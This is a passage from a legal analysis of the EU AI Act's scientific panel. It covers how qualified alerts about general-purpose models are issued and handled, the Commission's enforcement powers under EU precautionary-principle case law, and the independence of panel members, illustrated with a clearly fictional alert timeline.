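The panel sends the alert through a secure interface provided by the AI Office. The interface must also allow alerts to be corrected, modified, withdrawn and closed. The regulation does not specify whether the panel must vote again before changing or withdrawing an alert, which is another matter for the rules of procedure.

The Office must evaluate the alert and decide whether to take measures under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, which range from a request for information to a request that the provider restrict the model. If it decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board. The secretariat then appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission on the measures. If the Office decides not to act, it must close the alert.

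The AI Office must decide on a next step within two weeks of receiving the complete alert. Two weeks is short for judging a frontier model, but the Office doesn't have to finish that judgment by then. It has up to four months for the requests from national authorities under the Digital Omnibus.

The two-week deadline is also less strict than it looks. At any time before its decision, the Office may require more information, and the alert then no longer counts as complete. On the wording of Article 19, the two weeks run from receipt of a complete alert, so a new two-week period starts once the information arrives. The regulation does not limit how often the Office can do this, and it sets no consequence for missing the deadline.

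Part of this provision appears to come from the rules on the panel's requests for information. The Office may demand the extra material from "the requesting member" in order "to substantiate the request", although an alert is not a request and comes from the whole panel. In practice, whoever drafted the alert would presumably answer.

The AI Office's power to close an alert has few conditions. Article 19 does not require the Office to give reasons for closing one, although the regulation does require reasons when the Office refuses the panel's request for information from a provider or a national authority's request for the panel's help. The general EU law principle that authorities should give reasons for their decisions may fill this gap, but an explicit duty in the regulation would put the panel in a stronger position. The text does not prevent members from preparing a new alert with better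 evidence.

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 18 October 2024 and took comments until 15 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on European Commission draft implementing regulation*. The draft already covered how the panel would issue alerts, according to Bertuzzi's report for the news service MLex, *Draft rules for scientific experts to advise on AI rules' enforcement* (2024). LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) lists voting thresholds and deadlines among the main points of the final text, and reports changes to how the panel operates and carries out its tasks. It is less clear how far the Commission changed the majority for alerts or the two-week deadline.

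### A fictional alert, from draft to decision

The Commission had not announced any qualified alert by late November 2026, so this example is invented. Norrby Systems sells a general-purpose model called Tern-3, trained with 7 × 10^24 floating-point operations, below the threshold of 10^25. A panel member's university group gives Tern-3 the network address of a test copy of a hospital records system. The model breaks in on 14 of 20 attempts. Hospitals in nine EU countries use the same software.

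| Date in 2027 | What happens | Provision of the implementing regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Three members start drafting an alert on their own initiative | Article 7(2) |
| 25 January | At their request, the chair asks the secretariat for a hearing | Article 7(5) |
| 9 February | Hospital security staff and software engineers give evidence | Article 7(5) |
| 22 February | The drafters send the text to all 60 members | Rules of procedure |
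| 8 March | 31 members vote for the alert, 9 vote against and 20 do not vote | Article 18(1) |
| 9 March | The AI Office receives the alert and has until 23 March | Articles 18(3) and 19(2) |
| 19 March | The Office asks for the full test logs | Article 19(2) |
| 2 April | The logs arrive, and the Office now has until 16 April | Article 19(2) |
| 14 April | The Office informs the AI Board and decides to seek information from Norrby | Article 19(1) and (3) |

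The alert takes 93 days from the first draft to the decision, 36 of them after the Office first receives it. If the request for the logs had only paused the clock, the Office would have had four days left on 2 April and a deadline of 6 April. The alert passed narrowly, and would have failed with 30 votes in favour even if nobody had voted against it.

The drafters could cite both grounds. The break-ins point to a concrete risk to hospitals in several countries. If few other models can do the same, the break-ins also suggest that Tern-3 has the capabilities of a much larger model and should be classified as a model with systemic risk. On 14 April, however, the Office has only decided to ask questions. It could have closed the alert instead, in which case Norrby would have carried on selling Tern-3 as before.

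### From an alert to a classification

Suppose the Commission wants to classify Tern-3 as presenting systemic risk. Two articles of the Act deal with this, and they refer to alerts differently. Article 51(1)(b), as published on the European Commission's website, lets the Commission classify a model on its own initiative or "following a qualified alert from the scientific panel", which seems to include any qualified alert. Article 52(4), which covers the procedure, refers more narrowly to an alert under "Article 90(1), point (a)". But point (a) is the ground for alerts about concrete risk, and the classification ground is point (b).

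So the cross-references do not match. Read literally, Article 52(4) links classification to alerts about concrete risks and leaves out alerts about classification. This is probably a drafting mistake. Algolia's *Article 52b* page, which reproduces an earlier draft of the Act, already has the reference to point (a), so the mismatch predates the final version. The Digital Omnibus did not correct it, and it remains in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

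Reading the reference as deliberate does not fit the rest of Article 52(4), which requires the Commission to apply the criteria in Annex XIII. These mostly concern a model's size, capabilities and reach, which an alert on the classification ground would discuss. The argument for that reading is that a model with high-impact capabilities, the main condition in Article 51, already belongs in the category, and the Commission can designate it under Article 52(1) if the provider has failed to notify it. Article 52(4) would then be for other models, whose concrete risks had drawn the panel's attention.

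The mistake should matter little in practice, because the Commission can classify a model on its own initiative, whatever the panel has said. A provider might still raise the mistake in court. The panel could make such a challenge less likely by citing both grounds where the evidence supports them, and the Commission could do so by stating that it was also acting on its own initiative.

The implementing regulation has a similar gap. The Office must close an alert if it decides not to launch measures under Articles 91 to 93, but classification falls under Article 52. On a literal reading, if the evidence in an alert were already strong enough to classify the model, the Office would have to close the alert even as the Commission acted on it. The Office could avoid this by first asking the provider for information, which keeps the alert open and would usually be sensible anyway.

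Once the Commission has designated a model under Article 52(4), it must add the model to a public list, and the provider takes on the heavier duties for systemic risk. The provider can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision, and must give detailed reasons that have arisen since then.

### When could the panel first issue an alert?

Article 90 began to apply on 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date under Article 113. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* page lists the parts that began to apply a year earlier, including Chapter V on general-purpose models and Chapter VII on governance. The list does not include Chapter IX, which contains Article 90. The Digital Omnibus changed several other dates in Article 113 but not this list, as the consolidated version in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* confirms.

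The Commission seems to have taken a different view. Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (July 2025) that the Commission expected the AI Office to be able to act on qualified alerts from August 2025. The alerts were meant to help cover the year between when providers' duties began and when the Commission's enforcement powers did. Bertuzzi also described them as key to encouraging companies to adopt a voluntary code of practice.

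A legal argument supports the Commission's position. The chapters that applied from August 2025 include Article 68, which makes alerting the AI Office one of the panel's tasks, and Articles 51 and 52, which allow the Commission to classify a model after an alert. The implementing regulation, which sets out the detailed procedure, had been in force since 30 March 2025. But Article 68 provides for alerts "in accordance with Article 90", and Article 90 did not yet apply. It would have been safer to treat a warning from the panel during that year as advice on classification, which is also one of its tasks. The Commission could then have classified the model on its own initiative, with little need to call the warning an alert.

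In any case, the panel had no members to send an alert until June 2026, ten months into the twelve-month period that alerts were supposed to cover. Article 90 did not yet apply in the remaining two months.

During that year, the AI Office relied on what providers told it and on informal compliance talks. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative. The Office sent its first formal requests for information, which did not require an alert, on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect.

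## Is a qualified alert the risk assessment that the courts require?

Once the AI Office decides to act on an alert, it can use Articles 91 to 94 of the AI Act, which include the power to take a model off the European market. The *Pfizer* and *Alpharma* judgments require a scientific risk assessment before that kind of measure, but neither the Act nor the implementing regulation specifies which step is that assessment. The assessment could be the alert, the AI Office's own evaluation of the model, or the advice that panel members give once the Office has decided to act. The arguments for each are inferences from the wording of the rules and from judgments about other products, and a court might disagree with them.

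### From a request for information to a recall

The powers run roughly from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Step | Trigger in the Act | Who decides | Burden on the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Information is "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance", or the panel has made a substantiated request | The Commission | Answering by a deadline, with fines for misleading answers |
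| Model evaluation (Article 92) | The information is "insufficient" to assess compliance, or the Office wants "to investigate systemic risks at Union level" | The AI Office, after consulting the AI Board | Giving testers access to the model, possibly including its source code |
| Compliance measures (Article 93(1)(a)) | "Where necessary and appropriate" | The Commission | Doing what the Act already required |
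| Mitigation (Article 93(1)(b)) | The same, and an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level" | The Commission | Changing the model or its safeguards, usually while sales continue |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93(1)(c)) | "Where necessary and appropriate" | The Commission | Losing some or all EU sales |

The Commission can send a request for information without suspecting any danger. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request need only give its legal basis and purpose, list what the provider must supply, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. Panel members contributed questions to the requests that OpenAI and Anthropic received in autumn 2026, but the Commission's account of those requests mentions no alert.

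An evaluation does not require an alert either, although an alert is the typical occasion for one. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may investigate systemic risks "in particular following a qualified alert". This ground covers only models that already count as presenting systemic risk. To evaluate a model below the computation threshold, like the fictional Tern-3, the Commission would have to classify it as presenting systemic risk first or rely on the compliance ground, which applies when the provider's documents do not settle whether the provider is following the rules.

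On the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the words "serious and substantiated concern" oddly apply only to mitigation. Read literally, Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission asks a provider to add a safety filter, but not before it asks the provider to withdraw the model.

One explanation is that withdrawal is also a remedy for disobedience. If a company refuses for a year to write any technical documentation, the Commission does not need to test its model. But if the Commission orders withdrawal because of the risk, a court would probably expect at least as much evidence as it would to justify a filter. In *Alpharma*, the Court of First Instance repeated the general rule that an authority with a choice of suitable measures must take the least onerous one. The Commission would therefore have to explain why mitigation was not enough, and it could hardly do that without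 examining the model.

Courts may never examine the science behind many of these cases. The AI Office can start a structured dialogue before the Commission requests anything. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. A provider that has agreed to the outcome has little reason to sue.

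Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page shows that Article 94 gives providers procedural rights taken from the EU's general law on product inspections, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). Before making a decision, the authority must give the provider at least 10 working days to respond. The decision must state its exact grounds and tell the provider how to challenge it. In an urgent case the authority may act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and review the decision promptly.

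A company could have only ten working days to answer a technical case against its frontier model and contest the loss of its EU market. A provider facing a fine gets longer, at least 21 days, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed rules on evaluations and fines. But the duty to state exact grounds helps the company, because the Commission has to put its scientific reasons in writing.

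### Could the alert itself be the assessment?

A qualified alert could plausibly serve as the risk assessment that the courts require, because it is a reasoned document that a majority of the panel has adopted. The court in *Alpharma* accepted that an authority may have to act at very short notice, on whatever science is available. A good alert could give the Commission more scientific information than the Council had for bacitracin zinc, on which no EU committee had given an opinion.

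The Act's wording suggests that the risk assessment comes after the alert. According to the European Commission's text of Article 90, the Commission may use its powers after an alert "for the purpose of assessing the matter", which would be odd wording if the panel had already assessed it. Recital 163, also on the Commission's website, describes alerts as triggering follow-ups. The overview that artificialintelligenceact.eu published in July 2026 also treats an alert as allowing the Commission to ask questions, run evaluations and request measures.

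The standard of evidence is a bigger problem. According to the Court of First Instance, an authority must be able to tell from a risk assessment whether the risk exceeds the level it considers acceptable. But the panel can issue an alert on a "reason to suspect", without estimating any probability.

In the fictional case, Tern-3 broke into a test copy of a hospital records system on 14 of 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 85 percent. More testing would narrow that range, but even an exact figure would only give the chance that an attack works once somebody has launched it. The Commission would still not know how often anyone would try, whether the version on sale refuses such requests, or whether a hospital's security staff would notice the intruder in time. In the terms of the 2002 judgments, the alert identifies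 a hazard and begins to describe it, but contains little information about exposure.

An alert on the classification ground contains even less, since it doesn't have to name a harm at all.

The panel could still put a full assessment into an alert, and a court would presumably consider the document's contents rather than its title. Members who had spent months testing a model might produce such an assessment, but they would have to do so voluntarily and, as the previous section explained, without pay. Most alerts will probably justify an investigation but provide weak grounds for withdrawing a product.

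### Could it be the AI Office's evaluation?

The scientific risk assessment fits most naturally in the evaluation. Article 92 provides for evaluations "to investigate systemic risks", and Article 93 makes their findings a condition for mitigation measures. The test of "serious and substantiated concern" is close to what the court required in *Alpharma*, where the available data had to support the risk adequately but did not have to prove it conclusively.

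The evaluation is also likely to be the most thorough step. Under the European Commission's rules on evaluations, the Commission can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have. Neither a member drafting an alert nor the panel holding a hearing could obtain that access without the provider's consent.

The main difficulty is who carries out the assessment. The court said that an authority must entrust it to experts, who then advise the authority. The AI Office employs experts, but they work for the Commission, which will decide what to do about the model. Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint outside experts but does not require it to. It can issue an open call, pick from a standing list, hold a procurement procedure or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

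Appointing panel members to test the model would help with independence, but it would not amount to consulting the panel, because they would be acting on the Commission's behalf and the other members might never see the results. The European Commission's implementing regulation also requires a member to give up a current panel task if the evaluation work could compromise their impartiality in it. The member who knows the test results best might therefore be unable to draft the panel's view of the model.

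This matters because of the rule about consulting the competent committee. Segnana read the two feed-additive judgments as leaving most of the assessment to the committees set up at EU level. If a court applied that to AI, an evaluation by the AI Office alone would be vulnerable, however good the testing was. The Office must consult the AI Board beforehand, but the Board consists of member-state representatives. So did the Standing Committee, and the court refused in its 2002 judgments to accept that committee's 1998 discussions as scientific advice.

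The Office does seek outside views on its methods. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, for example, it asked experts for input on "embedded" evaluations of models with systemic risk. That advice is about how to test models in general, but a provider in court would ask what independent experts thought of the results for its own model.

An evaluation does not have to be a risk assessment either. Neither Article 92 nor the detailed rules require the Office to estimate a probability, cover the four steps of a full assessment or publish its findings. The Office could run 500 tests and report that the model completed 380 of them, without saying what this result meant for people in the EU.

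### Could it be the advice of three panel members?

After an alert, the secretariat must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors, in consultation with the panel's chair. Under Article 19(4) of the implementing regulation, they "advise the Commission in the adoption of the measures".

The three members could start work at the beginning of the process, because a request for information counts as a measure. They could help to frame the questions, read the answers, comment on an evaluation and still be involved when the Commission considered a restriction. An alert has to be written before the answers or the evaluation exist. Article 19(4) is also the only provision that guarantees the Commission will hear from panel members between an alert and a restriction.

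However, the role of the rapporteur and contributors is to advise on measures. Choosing a measure is risk management, and the regulation does not require them to assess the risk first. They also make up only a twentieth of a full panel, and the AI Office, which jointly runs the secretariat, helps choose them.

Article 19(4) does not require the three members' advice to be in writing, to give reasons or to be approved by the other members. The court did not accept SCAN's one-sentence reply about the rat study as an opinion, and a few comments in a video call with Commission officials could face the same objection. The secretariat must publish opinions and recommendations that the panel gives as part of its tasks, with exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests, but it is unclear whether this duty covers informal advice from three members.

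The panel could fix much of this in its rules of procedure. The rapporteur could draft a written opinion for all the members to adopt, and the rules could require that opinion to cover probability and severity separately from the choice of measure.

The safest course for the Commission therefore seems to be to combine the steps. It would use the alert to open the investigation and the evaluation to gather evidence, then ask the whole panel for a reasoned opinion on that evidence before deciding on a restriction. Nothing in the Act prevents this, since supporting enforcement is one of the panel's tasks and the Commission can appoint a rapporteur for any of them. The opinion would add time, perhaps several weeks, and the panel might disagree with the Office. But without it, the Commission would be relying on a court to accept the evaluation as enough.

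### Can the Commission restrict a model without the panel?

The Act allows the Commission to act under Article 93 without a qualified alert. That article does not mention the panel, and the Commission can act on the basis of its own requests and evaluations. A provider cannot rely on Article 19(4) in such a case, because the duty to appoint three advisers arises only after an alert.

The European Commission also has a faster route outside Articles 91 to 94. Under its rules on evaluations and fines, it may order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, meaning that an infringement appears likely at first sight. The rules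 do not require an evaluation or any contact with the panel. They have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

A provider could challenge the Commission's power to stop the sale of a model. The Commission adopted these rules under two provisions of the Act, which let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for fining proceedings. Stopping sales is much more than a procedural detail, so the provider could argue that only the legislature can grant such a power. The Commission would reply that proceedings may achieve little if the damage is done before they end. The outcome is unclear.

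Even if the power is valid, the case law may require the Commission to consult the panel. Consulting SCAN was optional too, but the court in *Alpharma* expected the institutions to ask the committee "set up for that purpose" unless circumstances were exceptional and there were adequate guarantees of objectivity.

The panel is probably the competent committee on whether a model poses a systemic risk, but it is less likely to be so on whether withdrawal is the right response. The European Commission calls it an "expert advisory body" and says that it advises on the assessment of models' impacts and risks. No other independent scientific body at EU level has that job under the Act. However, the legislature required the AI Office to consult the Board before an evaluation and inform the Board after an alert, but did not require it to consult the panel before a restriction. The omission looks deliberate.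 I still think the panel probably qualifies on systemic risk, because the court's reasoning was about the quality of the science and did not depend on a statutory duty to consult.

If so, a Commission that acted alone would have to explain why it could not obtain the panel's opinion and show that its other evidence was objective enough to make up for the gap. Urgency might justify the missing opinion, but only if a few days mattered. During the mad cow crisis, the Commission banned exports of British beef a week after the British committee's warning, and it still consulted its Scientific Veterinary Committee first. The Court of Justice upheld that ban, according to the case summary on Lexploria, a legal research site. A panel whose members can meet online should be able to give at least a short reasoned view in a week.

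A week may sometimes be too long. If a provider were about to publish the weights of a dangerous model (the numerical values that make it work), anyone could then copy them, and a recall would not retrieve the copies. The court took irreversibility into account when it upheld the ban on virginiamycin, and the same argument would favour acting first here. The Commission could then ask the panel for an opinion while the interim measure was in force. In 1998 the Council set a date for reviewing its ban in light of new research, and the Commission would be wise to do the same, although Article 93 does not require it.

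### What if the panel has declined to issue an alert?

The Commission can still act, since the panel has no veto. Its obligations would depend on what the panel did, and the events of 1998 roughly parallel each possibility.

| What the panel did | Closest parallel in 1998 | What the Commission would probably owe |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a reasoned opinion that the evidence does not show a serious risk | SCAN's July opinion on virginiamycin | An answer to those reasons at the same scientific level |
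| Voted down a draft alert without giving reasons | SCAN's one-sentence reply on the rat study | Its own scientific case, and an explanation of why it did not seek a proper opinion |
| Never looked at the model | The missing opinion on bacitracin zinc | The same, with reliable evidence from other bodies |

A failed vote is weak evidence that a model is safe, since an alert can fail because too few members took part. Members may also vote against an alert because they want more tests, or because they believe the Office is already investigating. A provider would cite the vote in court, but if the panel gave no reasons for it, the judges would have little to compare with the Commission's reasons.

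A reasoned opinion would be much harder for the Commission to disregard. Suppose the panel reviewed the Tern-3 tests and concluded that they exaggerated the danger because the test copy lacked the monitoring software that hospitals use. The Commission could respond with new tests showing that the model still broke in with the software running, or with data showing that many hospitals lack the software. Stressing the severity of an attack on a hospital would not answer the panel's point, which is about probability.

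The Commission could also accept the panel's findings in full and still restrict the model, on the ground that even a small chance of hospitals closing in nine countries is too much. That would be a judgement about acceptable risk, which the courts leave to the political institutions. The Commission would not need competing scientific evidence, but it would have to state the basis of its decision candidly, and the restriction would still have to be proportionate. It could not do this if the panel had found that the risk was only conjecture.

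The Commission would have a harder job than the Council did in 1998 in one respect, because the provider, unlike the antibiotic manufacturers, would normally have a right to a hearing. There it could present the panel's opinion and expect the Commission to reply.

### Where EU law makes the opinion compulsory

Food law is an example of what the legislature could have written into the AI Act. Under a 2003 regulation, a company that wants to sell food made from a new genetically modified crop must apply for authorisation. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), an agency separate from the Commission, gives an opinion on the product's safety before the Commission proposes a decision. If the draft decision differs from the opinion, the Commission must explain why.

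Even when the Commission must obtain a scientific opinion, that opinion does not bind it. In the *CEVA* case (C-198/03 P), the EU's committee on veterinary medicines had recommended adding progesterone, a hormone used in veterinary medicine, to the list of substances that need no limit on residues in food. The Commission had other scientific advice and delayed acting on the recommendation, and the Court of First Instance found the Community liable for the delay. According to the summary on Lexploria, the Court of Justice faulted that judgment in 2005 because the lower court had not explained why the Commission was obliged to follow the committee when other sources disagreed.

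The difference from the AI Act is therefore mostly procedural. If the Commission authorised a genetically modified food without asking EFSA, a court would normally annul the decision for that reason alone. The AI Act has no rule requiring the Commission to ask the panel before it restricts a model, so a provider challenging a restriction on that ground would have to persuade the judges that a principle from a dispute over animal feed applies to AI models, and that no exceptional circumstances excused the Commission.

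EU law on medicines lists the conditions for taking a product off the market. In a later *Artegodan* judgment, from 2010, the General Court held that the Commission must leave an authorisation in place unless it establishes that one of those conditions is met, as the extract on Lexploria shows. Article 93 of the AI Act has no such list for a recall, only the words "necessary and appropriate". That gives the Commission more freedom, but also less protection if a court asks what it had to establish.

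One reason for the looser design is that AI models, unlike genetically modified foods and medicines, need no approval before they are sold. EFSA and the medicines committees examine those products routinely as part of approval. New versions of AI models can also appear every few months. A compulsory opinion before every measure could leave a dangerous model on sale while 60 part-time experts arranged a meeting. It would be easier to defend requiring an opinion only before a permanent withdrawal, with an exception for emergencies. Food law has a similar exception that lets the Commission suspend the sale of a seriously dangerous product without waiting for EFSA.

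### Does the precautionary principle apply to AI models at all?

The AI Act never names the precautionary principle, so the Commission could argue that the requirements in *Pfizer* and *Alpharma* do not bind it when it enforces the Act. The EU treaties mention the principle only in connection with the environment. Article 1 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, lists improving the internal market and promoting the uptake of AI among the law's purposes, which makes the Act look unlike a law on pesticides.

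The courts have already rejected a version of this argument. The 1998 ban was an agricultural policy measure, but the Court of First Instance applied the precautionary principle to it because EU institutions must take health protection into account in all their policies. Two months later, in its first *Artegodan* judgment, the same court called precaution a general principle of EU law that covers public health, safety and the environment. The AI Act's stated purpose in Article 1 includes a "high level of protection" of all three. A court would therefore very probably apply the principle to a model that might help someone make a pathogen or shut down a hospital.

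It is less certain for other systemic risks. The Act's definition includes effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, and the cases about antibiotics and insecticides offer little guidance on, for example, a model that can manipulate voters. The Act covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but a provider could argue that the courts have never allowed an authority to ban a product on scientifically uncertain evidence of harm to rights or society.

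That provider's argument also shows why the Commission would gain little from denying that the precautionary principle applies. The principle lets an authority act before the science is settled, on condition that the risk has been assessed. Without the principle, the Commission would have to find authority in the Act's own wording for restricting a model on incomplete evidence, and a court might well require firmer proof of the danger. The Commission would still have to examine the case carefully and impartially, give reasons and keep the measure proportionate, because those duties apply to EU decisions whether or not they are precautionary.

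## Are the panel's members independent, and is their work open to scrutiny?

The 2002 judgments largely left open what makes an individual expert independent. Panel members might have ties to the companies whose models they examine, which could help a provider overturn a restriction in court. They might also be reluctant to contradict the Commission, which appointed them and decides what happens to their alerts, and that reluctance could keep some alerts from reaching a vote.

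### Jobs, contracts and shares

Article 68 of the Act requires members to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, but it does not define independence. As reproduced on the website euaiact.com, the article also requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent potential conflicts of interest".

Article 10 of the European Commission's implementing regulation is more specific. During the two-year term, a member may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider "which could affect" the member's independence. This last condition allows members to hold ordinary contracts, such as a paid chatbot subscription. The Commission's call for experts left it out and, read literally, would have excluded every subscriber. But the condition also means that someone, mainly the secretariat, must decide which contracts could affect independence.

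The rule leaves several kinds of ties open:

- **Past employment.** Under the call, candidates had to be free of providers from the day they applied. A researcher could have left an AI company on 12 September 2025 and applied two days later.
- **Shares.** Article 10 does not mention them, so it does not expressly stop a former employee from keeping shares in the company.
- **Research grants.** A company that funds a professor's laboratory usually signs the contract with the university, which makes the university the contracting party.
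- **An employer's contracts.** If a provider pays an organisation to test its model, the organisation's staff have no contract with the provider themselves.

These gaps may be smaller than they appear. The Act ranks above the implementing regulation, so a member with a large shareholding could comply with Article 10 of the regulation and still lack the independence required by Article 68 of the Act. A court could also read the ban on jobs and contracts as a minimum requirement, since the regulation separately requires impartiality and objectivity.

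The Commission first proposed a stricter rule. Its October 2024 draft barred experts from having "financial or other interests" in a provider and listed "absence of conflict of interest" among the selection criteria, according to the *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL). The ICCL welcomed this and asked the Commission to make any candidate with a declared conflict ineligible. The final text contains neither phrase. LexisNexis pointed out that it also does not expressly treat work for think tanks or rights holders as a problem. Rights holders include publishers and record companies, some of which have sued AI companies over training data, so a provider might object to a panel member who works for one.

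### What members have to declare

Every applicant had to fill in the declaration of interests attached to the European Commission's call. The form covers most of the ties that Article 10 leaves open. Applicants had to declare jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts and advisory board seats from the previous five years. They also had to declare research support from the same period, financial or otherwise, both to themselves and to "the research entity to which you belong". Finally, they had to list relevant patents, public positions they had defended, and any interests of a spouse, parent or child that could seem to undermine the applicant's independence.

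The form's question about shares covers only current investments worth more than €10,000 in any one business or carrying at least 5 percent of the votes. Someone with €9,000 in each of four AI companies, €36,000 in total, could answer no, although a catch-all question at the end might still require them to mention these investments.

Commission staff decide whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict of interest. The form defines a conflict as an interest that may compromise a person's independence or that others may reasonably think does so. If staff find one, they can reject the candidate or appoint them with restrictions, such as staying out of certain discussions or votes.

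Excluding a member from voting on an alert under these restrictions has the same effect as a vote against it. The fictional Tern-3 alert passed with exactly the 31 votes it needed. Suppose two of those 31 members worked for an organisation that tests models for one of Norrby's rivals. If the secretariat had excluded them, the alert would have failed with 29 votes, but if it had let them vote, Norrby could later have argued in court that the vote was biased. Seeking more than 31 votes is a practical way to address this problem.

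### Where the members work

The European Commission's list of members gives their names and nationalities but not their employers, though the same page links to a document with their biographies and declarations of interest. Separate announcements give the workplaces of 13 of the 60 members. A notice from ELLIS (2026), a network of European machine-learning researchers, covers ten. The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Future of Intelligence AI panel members announced* adds two, and CAIS's *Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026) adds one.

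| Type of workplace | Members |
|---|---|
| University | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, José Hernández-Orallo and Lorenzo Pacchiardi (Cambridge), Alessandro Abate (Oxford), Fredrik Heintz (Linköping) |
| University and research institute or centre | Javier Del Ser (Basque Country and TECNALIA), Maarten de Rijke (Amsterdam and the Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence), Mario Fritz (Saarland and CISPA), Sebastian Cygert (Gdańsk University of Technology and NASK), Zhijing Jin (Toronto and a Max Planck institute) |
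| Research institutes | Maksym Andriushchenko and Sahar Abdelnabi (both at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and a Max Planck institute) |
| Nonprofit research organisation | Mantas Mazeika (Center for AI Safety) |

Twelve of the 13 therefore work at universities or research institutes, including NASK, a Polish national research institute. The sample probably overstates the share of academics, since most of the names come from a research network. None of the 12 works at a specialist evaluation company. But the European Commission said in its June announcement that the panel had experience in frontier AI, technical auditing and industry, so some of the other 47 members have probably worked for or alongside AI companies.

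Appointment notices do not establish whether any member's organisation has an agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic for access to their models, because employers would not normally disclose contracts there. The declarations of interest are a better place to look. Free access to an unreleased model would arguably count as non-monetary support to the employer, which the member should then have declared. Outside evaluators can hardly test unreleased models without an access agreement, so having one would not be a sign of wrongdoing.

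Three of the 13, including the chair, work at the same Cambridge centre. The regulation limits the number of members from each European country but not from each employer. If an employer of several panel members had a research contract with a provider, the same question would arise for all of them.

### A university hospital and a drug for alcohol dependence

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has dealt with conflicts of interest for much longer than the AI Office has. Its committees advise the Commission on whether to authorise medicines, and many of the doctors who know a disease best have also worked for the companies that make drugs for it. Two recent Court of Justice judgments concern such experts.

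The first, *Pharma Mar* (C-6/21 P), dates from June 2023. The Commission had refused to authorise a cancer drug made by the Spanish company Pharma Mar. The company objected that one of the experts consulted worked at a university hospital with a small drug-making unit. EMA's policy in principle excludes employees of pharmaceutical companies from its work. The court held that such a unit does not automatically make a university hospital a "pharmaceutical company", according to Global Compliance News, a legal news site. IEU Monitoring, which follows EU affairs, reports that EMA must reconcile the impartiality of its experts with the public interest in the best possible scientific advice.

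The same question could arise under the AI Act, whose definition of a provider covers public bodies and free products. A university that releases its own language model or translation tool may be a provider, which would make all its professors employees of a provider. Systems built only for research are exempt, but many universities also use AI for other purposes. *Pharma Mar* supports the sensible reading that a professor of cybersecurity can stay on the panel even if another department at her university has released a chatbot.

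The second judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (C-291/22 P, 2024), is less favourable to the panel. A French company applied in June 2018 to sell Hopveus, a drug for alcohol dependence. EMA's committee for human medicines gave a negative opinion in October 2019. The company asked for a re-examination, for which the committee convened a special group of experts. After a second negative opinion, the Commission refused the application in July 2020. The company sued, arguing among other things that two members of the expert group were not impartial.

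The company lost in the General Court but won on appeal on 14 March 2024. LexisNexis reports that the Court of Justice annulled the refusal because some of the experts had conflicts of interest. The ties at issue included consulting for the industry and serving as principal investigator on clinical trials, where the drug under assessment might compete with another company's product.

The company did not have to prove actual bias, because EMA cannot avoid its duty of objective impartiality by asking an applicant for such proof, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024) explains. According to Global Compliance News (2024), an expert's overlapping roles can create a conflict of interest even if the expert behaves properly, and one member's conflict can compromise the whole committee.

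Van Bael & Bellis' *Court of Justice of European Union Clarifies Impartiality Requirements for Experts* (2024) notes that the court also found that EMA had breached its own procedural guidelines. One of the company's complaints was that EMA had set up a special group instead of consulting its standing group on psychiatry. The scientific panel could face similar complaints if it doesn't follow its rules of procedure, so it should not promise steps that it may not have time to take.

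Within days of the ruling, EMA annulled the advice that its neurology group had given on 11 March about Leqembi, an Alzheimer's drug, which delayed the drug's approval. Citeline's *Leqembi’s EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* called the ruling's impact unprecedented and said that the annulment was unrelated to the product.

### Could one conflicted member undo a restriction?

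*D & A Pharma* is based on the right to good administration in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also binds the Commission in AI cases. If the Commission restricted a model on the panel's advice, the provider could search the members' declarations for ties to its competitors. The provider would not have to prove that members with such ties had voted out of self-interest.

Almost any tie to a leading AI company could matter, because general-purpose models compete with one another across a wide range of uses. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, so restricting one company's model could send customers straight to the others. The EMA policy that applied in the Hopveus case was based on the view that an expert's interest in any one product matters less in a crowded market, but that argument is weaker when there are so few competitors.

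The first of the Commission's two good replies would be that the panel has 60 members, and one vote among 40 or 50 has less influence than one voice in a small expert group. This would be more persuasive if the conflicted member had not drafted the alert and the majority did not depend on their vote, but the court's language about a whole committee makes it uncertain whether that would be enough.

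The other reply is that an alert only opens an investigation. If the AI Office then tested the model itself and reached its own conclusions, a court might find the alert too remote from the final decision to affect it. In the Hopveus case, the conflicted experts advised the Commission through a committee, so a conflict can matter even when the advice is indirect, but their advice was still about the product's authorisation. If the Commission asked the panel for a full opinion to strengthen its scientific case, it would therefore also give the provider more reason to examine who wrote that opinion.

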